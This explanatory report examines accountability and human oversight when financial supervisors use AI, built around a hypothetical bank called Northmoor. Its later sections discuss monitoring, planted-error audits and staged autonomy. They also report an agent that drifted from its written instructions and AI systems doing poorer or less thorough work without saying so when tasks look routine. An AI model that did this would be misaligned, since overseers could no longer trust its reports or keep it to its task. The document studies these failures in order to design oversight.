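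The head of supervision meets these conditions if she introduces a model that she knows will sometimes be wrong. Suppose it issues 600 orders a year, and tests suggest that 1% of them will go to sound banks. She has accepted about six such orders a year, even though she can't know that Northmoor will receive one. A parliamentary committee can ask her why that number is acceptable, how quickly the authority would notice the errors and what it offers the affected banks.

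Matthias anticipates this reply and rejects it because a statistic about a machine's average performance doesn't rule out any particular error. That is true, but a public authority makes policy for hundreds of banks, and its leaders routinely answer for the average results of their policies. A minister who raises a speed limit doesn't know who will die as a result, but she is still expected to defend the new limit.

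*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes that this reply has a limit, since there may be nobody to blame if nobody could have foreseen the kind of error. The error in Northmoor's case seems to have been foreseeable, because banks introduce new accounts all the time and the designers could easily have tested the model on an unfamiliar code. A more unusual fault, such as a model reacting to the way a bank words its footnotes, might not be foreseeable. The authority could still explain what happened, compensate the bank and repair the model, so it could be accountable in Bovens's sense even if nobody was to blame.

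*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and argues that such a gap might not matter much, because a technical fix can prevent a repeat without punishing anyone. This underrates how much the possibility of punishment can speed up the fix. The officials behind Robodebt could have stopped the averaging at any time, but a public inquiry found that they let it continue for years.

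### The person nearest the machine

Leaders who can answer for a system won't necessarily do so. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on a human operator who had little control. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

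One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them wrongly pulled the nose up. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, as he should have, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. American news reports focused more on the pilots' confusion than on the manufacturer, which knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but hadn't yet done so on this plane.

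An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's own emergency braking didn't work while Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was partly to blame, as investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that almost always works and taking over within seconds, which people do badly.

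Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. She also describes an exception, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer got the blame rather than the technicians. By the time the press reported the accidents, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the software. This suggests that a forum should see the logs before it hears from the official.

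An official who approved Northmoor's freeze in twenty minutes may become a crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's mistake. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that oversight rules shift accountability from agency leaders, who decide how a system works, to frontline staff with little power over it. The head of supervision can tell parliament that a qualified official reviewed the order, which she could not do if the process were fully automated. Leaders therefore have a selfish reason to keep a person in the loop even if the review adds nothing.

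To judge the official fairly, a forum would need to know what she could see, how long she had, and what happened to colleagues who refused to sign. She deserves some of the blame if she had the savings figures and an hour to read them, but if she saw only "92%, breach", most of it belongs to whoever designed the screen.

### When the guideline and the decision are the same thing

A human supervisor who makes mistakes can get more training, lose her job or even face prosecution. Danielsson and Uthemann ask what would replace these measures if an authority used a single AI engine for all its supervisory decisions. The engine would repeat a mistake at every similar bank, and the authority couldn't suspend it as it would an official, because nobody else would be doing the work.

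They also argue that appeals work differently when a learned model makes the decision. When a bank challenges an official's decision, she explains her reasoning and the authority explains the guidelines it gave her. A court can then tell whether she misapplied a good guideline or correctly applied a bad one, and so whether the authority should retrain her or rewrite the guideline. A learned model doesn't separate the guideline from its application, because the same internal numbers that produced Northmoor's 92% also produce the results for the other 399 banks. If the designers retrain the model to correct Northmoor's result, they may also change the results for banks that had no problem.

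An authority can restore part of the separation. It could let the model estimate only the outflows and keep the 100% minimum as a written rule. A court could then at least tell when the estimate was wrong but the rule was sound. The authority could also give a language model a written rulebook to apply, which would make the guideline readable again, though someone would still have to test whether the model follows it.

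### Running the decision again

Software has an advantage here that Danielsson and Uthemann don't discuss. If the authority has kept a proper log, its staff can rerun Northmoor's March report through the model with only the account code changed. If the ratio comes out at 120%, they have found the cause in an afternoon. They can then run the same test on the reports of all 400 banks and might find five others that use the new code, including two that are about to receive an order.

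An official can't decide a past case afresh, because she knows how it ended, and she may have thought of the reasons she gives a court only after deciding. Her habits are also hard to detect from outside. Measuring how US bank examiners differ took thousands of examination records. An authority that uses a single model can, if it looks for an error, find it and correct it at every bank at once.

The log has to contain enough to repeat the decision: the exact version of the model, the data as they were at the time, and the settings, including those that control random variation in a language model's answers. If an AI agent searched the web before it drafted the order, the log also needs copies of the pages it read, since they may have changed.

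Even a perfect rerun doesn't replace an explanation. Matthias points out that people can read and correct the explicit rules in older AI systems, but can find out what a neural network has learned only by testing it. A test can establish that the account code made the difference, but a court can't learn from it why a supervisor should treat such accounts as risky, or why a freeze was a proportionate response. A rerun gives the forum information, but someone still has to justify the order and face the consequences.

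### May an official pass on her power?

A financial supervisor needs authority to give orders to private banks, even if it never makes a mistake. In a parliamentary democracy, as Bovens describes it, voters delegate power to their representatives, who delegate most of it to ministers, who delegate much of it to officials and more or less independent agencies. Accountability runs in the opposite direction, from officials to ministers to parliament and finally to voters at an election.

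The law deliberately limits elected governments' control over central banks. It makes governors hard to remove so that a government can't force them to cut interest rates before an election. In return, it gives them a mandate, such as keeping prices stable, and the people who hold this power are publicly known, serve limited terms and appear regularly before parliament.

A governor who leaves decisions to an AI system gives her power to something that parliament didn't appoint and can't question. If a company supplies the system, that power may in practice go to the company. For example, if the company updates the model one night and twice as many banks receive orders the next morning, supervisory policy has changed without any official choosing to change it.

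The EU's Court of Justice faced a comparable problem in the 1958 Meroni case. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a scheme for scrap metal. The court held that the Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks whose performance it could check, but not wide discretion, because that would transfer the actual responsibility. By this reasoning, software that applies a published threshold is fairly harmless, but a model that weighs the safety of depositors against the loans a bank would have made is much harder to defend.

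Supporters of rules can argue that an algorithm could strengthen accountability if parliament voted on it. If parliament set the formula for a lending freeze, every bank could read it, no official could apply it more gently to a bank whose director she likes, and nobody could change it without another vote. Voters who disliked the result would know which politicians to blame. At present they would have to blame an official they have never heard of, who used discretion that parliament gave her in one vague sentence.

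This is a good argument for a short formula. It works less well for a learned model, because members of parliament can't read millions of weights and foresee what they are approving. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) lists "acceptance through ignorance" as one way delegation to computer systems goes wrong, and a vote on such a model would come close to it. The paper derives a duty of transparency, towards the public or auditors, from the principle of democratic self-government. Parliament could follow this approach by voting on a limit it can understand, for instance that no more than one order in 200 may go to a sound bank, and having auditors check the model against it.

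Scrutiny would also have to come earlier. Tech Policy Press' *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* observes that officials settle a system's priorities when they design and authorise it, while politicians come under pressure only once the results are visible. Bovens defines accountability as retrospective, but he notes that some parliaments also question ministers in advance. In Denmark, a very active parliamentary committee does this before ministers negotiate in Brussels. A committee could question the head of supervision in the same way before a model goes into use, when changing a threshold takes a few days' work and no bank has lost any customers.

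### From deciding to designing and auditing

The official who used to decide Northmoor's case could end up in any of several jobs:

| Role | What she does | What she has to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Decider | Investigates the bank and chooses a measure | Her judgement of the bank |
| Approver | Compares a draft with the file, then signs or overrides it | What she checked, and why she agreed |
| Monitor | Watches many orders and stops or reverses some | The orders she could have stopped |
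| Designer | Chooses the data, thresholds and permitted measures | The errors that her choices made likely |
| Auditor | Examines finished cases, including banks that the system passed | The faults she should have found and reported |

Someone who approves a model's decisions needs most of the knowledge required to make them, plus some idea of how the model fails. The EDPS defines human oversight as monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. Monitoring is more thankless than approving, because good monitoring leaves little visible trace, while a single failure may be reported in the press.

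The designer gains the discretion that the others lose. When she decides how the model treats an unfamiliar account code, she affects more banks than most examiners do in a career. But she may be a programmer or contractor who has never met a banker or appeared before a parliamentary committee, and even her boss may see her choice as a technical detail. An authority can reduce this problem by having a named senior official approve such choices and explain them in writing. Britain already makes banks assign important functions to named senior managers, and the FCA applies the same principles to its own leaders.

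The auditor is the only one of the five who looks for errors that no bank has complained about. She will often have to tell the head of supervision that a system the head introduced is faulty, so the head shouldn't decide on her promotion.

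## How can human oversight stay effective as AI improves?

An auditor can find a system's faults only while her authority still employs people who can recognize a good decision. Danielsson and Uthemann think authorities may lose this ability without choosing to give it up. In their account, the leaders limit AI to advice and keep a human in the loop. The advice costs little and is usually right, so staff come to trust it and managers use the system for harder tasks. Because the system also works out the options, the human may have to choose between one that looks sensible and one that looks disastrous. Eventually the authority can't work without the system, and nobody dares to switch it off. AI is then making the decisions, although no law or job description has changed.

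### Evidence for the drift

The evidence is strongest for the role of trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if this took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. The US housing officials who reportedly had to justify any objection to an AI's recommendations faced a similar obstacle.

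People don't always defer to AI, though. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists checked a first opinion from either an AI or a colleague. When the opinion was wrong, they were about twice as likely to overturn it if it came from the AI. Neither experiment followed people for years, so neither can show that people who learn to trust AI on easy tasks will also trust it on hard ones.

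Danielsson and Uthemann compare the way AI systems frame options to the way human advisers do, who also like to make their preferred option look good. Xu and colleagues come closest to measuring this. On the questions where the AI was least confident, people who saw its wrong answers adopted them more often than not. This didn't happen when people answered parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. The study is evidence that seeing an answer influences people, but not that AI systems choose options to steer them.

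A supervisor could test with fairly little effort whether the system's framing leaves out options. If the system offers a lending freeze or no action at Northmoor Bank, a colleague who has seen the file but not the system's options could write her own list. It might include daily liquidity reports, which the system left out.

The last step, dependence, can arise because staff lose their skills or because the authority relies on one supplier.

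### Do professionals lose skill?

The best measurements come from medicine. Endoscopists search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and clinics record how often they find one. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find adenomas. The study covered 19 endoscopists who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to the science news service Scimex. In colonoscopies done without AI, their detection rate fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards.

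*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study didn't report how long the endoscopists spent looking, and other measures of their performance didn't fall significantly. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, since even with AI the endoscopists found them in 25.3% of procedures, below the original 28.4%.

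A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
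| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced group while they had it, and neither group's performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the trial was too small to rule out a serious loss. For the experienced group, a fall to roughly 23%, almost as large as the drop in Poland, is within the margin of error.

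Randomised experiments have found that people can do worse on their own after using an AI assistant for only minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some online participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems and removed it without warning before the last three. These participants solved 57% of the remaining problems, compared with 74% for people who had never had the assistant. In a second experiment with a fairer comparison, the figures were 71% and 77%. Participants who had mostly asked for answers scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so the hints may not explain the difference.

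Wrong answers carried no penalty, so some participants may have lost interest rather than ability. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also points out that such experiments don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

None of these studies tested economists or bank supervisors, whose skills may be more at risk. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites research that unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. For example, airline pilots who rely on automation retain the physical skills of manual flight better than the cognitive ones. Supervision is almost entirely cognitive work, and a supervisor may see a failing bank only once in several years, so she has little practice to begin with. By contrast, an economist who estimates wage growth every quarter at least finds out when her estimates get worse.

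### Better software, weaker backup

Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show why even a well-run organisation might let its skills decline. People and an automated checker both look for errors. As the checker improves, extra human skill prevents fewer errors, so the organisation spends less on practice and training. The model then lets the checker fail:

| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
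|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures depend on invented inputs. In the same example, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors on average over the long run, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. Letting skills decline can therefore be reasonable if failures are rare and errors do no more harm during failures than at other times. The second condition is hard to assume in bank supervision, because a model is most likely to fail in a crisis, when errors do the most harm.

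Training people after the failure takes time. Suppose staff lose 10% of their capability each quarter and new training takes four quarters to have any effect. They have to handle the current quarter and the next three with the capability they already have, so the authority must start with 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37, times the capability it needs.

### Losing access to a model

A supplier or a foreign government can also cut off an authority's access to an AI model. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, described such a case in her speech *Where AI risks meet* (2026). According to The Brussels Times, a US export-control directive in June 2026 covered two advanced models, and their provider suspended access. Europe abruptly lost both models. The general-purpose model returned some weeks later, but the other remained available only to organisations that the US government had vetted.

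*EZB/Lagarde* (Bentzien, 2026) reports that Lagarde saw no visible disruption to the financial system from the June episode, but worried about a future in which almost every institution depends on a few models to adjust its trading or find weaknesses in its own systems. She wants Europe to develop its own AI. *Lagarde* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States hosts 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and Europe 5%. The June episode is good evidence that access to AI can vanish overnight, but weaker evidence that authorities already depend on it.

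European models would reduce the risk from US export controls, but a European supplier can also go bankrupt or have a long outage. A supervisor can protect itself more cheaply by keeping a downloaded model on its own computers as a backup. Danielsson and Uthemann note that open-source systems running on fairly modest machines are good enough for many of an authority's tasks. The supervisor would have to test the backup on its own cases before relying on it, and repeat the test when those cases change.

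A shared supplier causes problems even when access never fails. If Northmoor's AI recommends a trade because it underestimates a risk, and the supervisor checks the trade with the same model, the check will probably repeat the mistake. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore advise authorities to use different systems from the firms they supervise. If an authority uses several models, their answers will sometimes differ, and the authority will need someone who can judge which is right.

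### Two thousand alerts a day

Skilled reviewers also need enough time. Suppose a supervisor's software raises 2,000 alerts a day and each takes 15 minutes to check:

2,000 × 15 minutes = 30,000 minutes = 500 hours

If a system raises 2,000 alerts a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, twenty reviewers working seven hours a day can check 560. The backlog grows by 1,440 a day and reaches 7,200 after five days. To keep up, the authority would need 72 reviewers, or the twenty would have to spend only 4.2 minutes on each alert. Shorter reviews are more likely because they require no new budget.

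If the software passes 10% of the alerts to people, reviewing those 200 takes 50 hours and leaves 90 hours to spare. Reviewers could spend up to 42 minutes on each alert, or use the spare time to audit 360 of the other 1,800. But the software closes those 1,800 by itself. If 40 of the day's alerts concern real problems and the software escalates 36 of them, it wrongly closes four a day, or about 1,000 in a working year.

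Medicine offers evidence that selective review can work. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 106,000 women. AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, while detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. The researchers could also count the cancers that appeared between screenings, and they found no more than with standard reading. Financial supervisors rarely get such clear feedback about what they missed.

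Systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. With 2,000 alerts a day and 15 minutes per review, the first system would require 196 hours of review a day and the second 148, both more than the twenty reviewers could manage.

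Alerts also tend to arrive together. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that a surge of alerts can greatly delay correction of an AI agent's actions. At frontier AI companies, less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. If a market panic produced 10,000 alerts in a day, escalating 10% of them would create 250 hours of work, at 15 minutes per alert. The authority should therefore decide in calm times which alerts can wait.

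### Which alerts should go to a person?

It is safer for an authority to escalate cases based on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily officials could undo it than based on the model's confidence, which is often high even when the model is wrong.

Suppose a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each case, at a cost of €20, the system is wrong in 1% of cases, and she catches 40% of its errors. She then prevents one error in every 250 cases, at a cost of €5,000. If we ignore the correct decisions she wrongly changes, her review is worthwhile when an average error does more than €5,000 of lasting harm. A mistaken request for a missing figure might cost a bank €500 of staff time, while a mistaken lending freeze could cost it millions. The supervisor could let the software send the request but require an official to approve the freeze. The main drawback of this remedy is that someone has to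 estimate these harms and update the estimates.

### Recording the official's view first

An official who writes down her own judgement before she sees the AI's can't simply copy it, but it is less clear whether this improves the final decision. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors diagnosed difficult cases with a language model. Those who consulted it first scored 85%, and those who recorded their own assessment first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better.

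Recording a judgement before consulting the AI took doctors 57 to 92 seconds longer per case, depending on whether the comparison included those who hadn't followed the instructions. At 92 seconds, 200 escalated alerts would need about five extra hours a day. The authority would get a record of its officials' judgement without AI, which it needs to tell whether that judgement is getting worse. It could collect enough of these records from one case in ten. It should also hide the official's view from the model, because Everett and colleagues saw signs that the doctor's answer influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis.

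A well-chosen question can also reduce overreliance. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. A prompt about a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't add to their mental effort. Participants thought a different prompt was more helpful, so an authority shouldn't choose between prompts by asking its staff which they prefer.

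### Planting errors

An authority can test whether reviewers notice mistakes by planting some. For example, it might swap two of Northmoor's figures in a draft order, give the draft to a reviewer, and withdraw it before it reaches the bank. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

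The test needs correct drafts as well, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. Gan and Gan recommend a standard measure that combines both results:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct cases flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and flags 5% of correct drafts scores 0 + 1.645 = 1.645. One who catches 79% but flags 20% gets the same score. The second reviewer is no better at telling good drafts from bad ones, but objects more readily. During an outage, objecting more readily may still be better if a false alarm only causes a short delay.

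A test with 100 faulty and 100 correct drafts takes 50 hours at 15 minutes per draft. If the reviewers catch half the errors, their true detection rate is probably between 40% and 60%. The authority would learn very little about one reviewer from ten planted errors, so it should pool results before drawing conclusions.

Planted errors should also enter at the start of the pipeline. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes measuring the share of planted errors that neither the AI monitors nor the people find. If software escalates 90% of faulty cases and reviewers catch half of those, the whole process catches 45%, but a test of the reviewers alone would show 50%.

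### Auditing what the system passed

Random audits can find problems that the software didn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for food stamps and finds that looking beyond the flagged cases helped more than perfecting the AI. If reviewers looked only at cases flagged by an AI that caught every error it was capable of detecting, 21 jurisdictions would reach the study's target. With a weaker AI and ordinary review of other cases as well, 25 would.

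Audits must check more cases when errors are rare. If 300 randomly chosen cases contain no errors, the authority can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. At 15 minutes a case, this takes 75 hours, less than the 90 hours the twenty reviewers have to spare each day. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases and 750 hours. The audits must also be thorough, because a hurried auditor may find no errors even when there are some.

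### A second model

Another model can do part of the checking. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. A supervisor should therefore still have a person check a file for missing information.

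Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which also increase with a second model. If two models each wrongly flag 5% of 2,000 cases independently, reviewers get 195 false alarms instead of 100, which adds about 24 hours of work a day. The second model also needs access to the original documents. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer that could look up one line of a company's accounts caught a third of the planted errors. With nine lookups, it caught them all.

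### Days without AI

Good results with AI don't show that staff could manage without it. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that once AI assistance ended, people did worse on logic puzzles than predicted from their assisted work. An authority has to test its staff without AI to know what they can do on their own.

Other professions already require practice. Gan and Gan describe the US rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to stay active. Those who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before they return, and all operators take an annual operating test. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings within 90 days. Such rules work only if someone checks compliance. US regulators encouraged pilots to fly manually more often, but an auditor found in 2016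 that the regulators could not determine how often pilots did so.

If each of the twenty reviewers worked without AI for one day a month, it would take 140 hours a month, or about 5% of their time. They could work through old cases whose outcomes the authority knows, including a bank that failed for an unusual reason. Practising only routine alerts would be a poor use of the day, because that is the skill they are least likely to need in an emergency.

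### The auditable agent loop

Logs that let staff rerun a decision are useful for supervising AI as well as for handling complaints. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, uses them to supervise an AI agent that does far more work than anyone could check step by step. Shin is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, but the method is his research, not the bank's official procedure.

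The agent had to improve a method for combining 23 professional forecasts of euro-area growth. Shin gave it written instructions, one script it could edit, and a scoring program it could not edit. The agent changed the script, ran the scoring program, and kept the change if the forecast error fell; otherwise it restored the previous version. A log recorded every attempt, including failures, and Shin kept each version of the script so that anyone could recompute its score.

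Three separate searches made 661 attempts, using forecasts up to 2016. Only after they had finished did Shin add data for 2017 to 2025 and test the three winning scripts once. An error of 1 in this table equals that of a simple average of the forecasts:

| Method | Error in the search period | Error in 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Best average of up to six forecasters | 0.954 | 0.974 |
| Search 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
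| Search 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| Search 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

All three winners looked good in the search period, but the third did worse than the simple average on new data. With only 36 quarters of new data, even the second search's advantage could be due to chance.

The log also showed how far the agent had drifted from its task. Its instructions prohibited combining the original method with others, but also encouraged radical ideas if it got stuck. The second search ended up with a largely different method. The third stayed closest to the task and did worst on new data, so an authority that cares about both obedience and accuracy has to check them separately. Shin's setup would automatically detect any change to the scoring program, but not a breach of the instructions written in ordinary language.

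Checking all 661 attempts for 15 minutes each would have taken 165 hours, but a reviewer can instead approve the data and the scoring rule beforehand, look at the points in the log where the method changed, and run the final test herself. This kind of review needs no special software, but it only works for outputs that can be scored within minutes, such as forecasts, and not for judgments such as whether Northmoor's managers are competent. The agent's language model may also have read about the years in the final test, so even a good result there doesn't prove that the forecasting method works.

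### Poor work that looks fine

AI systems have sometimes done worse work without saying so, as OpenAI reported in November 2026. A reviewer who only looks for mistakes may not notice this. For example, every figure in an analysis of Northmoor could be right even though the system never compared the bank with its closest competitors.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. A supervisor makes the same mistake if she confirms that a report's totals add up but doesn't recalculate the outflows from Northmoor's new savings accounts.

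The authority can also mix old cases that experts have already analyzed thoroughly into the system's normal work. If the system finds eight of ten important points when the task looks like a test but only five when it looks routine, the authority learns that the system is less thorough on tasks that look routine, which proofreading wouldn't have revealed. This is one of the more expensive checks because experts have to prepare the cases and replace them regularly.

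### From advice to autonomy

With these measurements, an authority could give a system more freedom gradually, and separately for each task:

| Stage | Who acts | What would justify the next stage | What would reverse the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Officials decide without seeing the AI's answer | Independent graders find its answers at least as good over several hundred cases | Not applicable |
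| Advice | An official approves each action | Reviewers catch most planted errors, but their overrides no longer improve results | Reviewers miss planted errors that they catch without AI |
| Monitored action | The system takes reversible actions, and an official can stop them | Officials stop planted errors in time, and withdrawn actions leave little harm | The backlog grows, or reversals come too late |
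| Automatic action within limits | The system acts, and officials audit it | No further stage | Audits find too many errors, or staff fail a drill without AI |

The condition for leaving the advice stage has two parts because human overrides can be useless for two different reasons. Reviewers may have nothing left to correct, or they may no longer recognise mistakes. Planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them helps to show which is the case. The authority should relax its control only if reviewers can still recognise mistakes but have none left to correct.

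The authority should return a task to a silent trial whenever the model version or the rules change. The trial can be short if the authority has kept its logs, since it can run several hundred past cases through the new version overnight and have graders review the differences.

One objection is that waiting for evidence does harm if the AI is already better than the officials. The delay is small for payment alerts, because 300 cases arrive in a few hours. But in a country where two banks fail each year, 300 real cases would take 150 years to collect, and the quality of simulated failures depends on the experts who invent and grade them. Decisions to close a bank would therefore have to stay at the advice stage, apart from emergency measures with triggers that officials have set in advance.

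Reversing a step toward automation also requires people who can do the work. If audits force the supervisor to return 200 alerts a day to human review, it needs at least eight reviewers who can handle them properly. If it has since cut the team to three, it will probably leave the system running.
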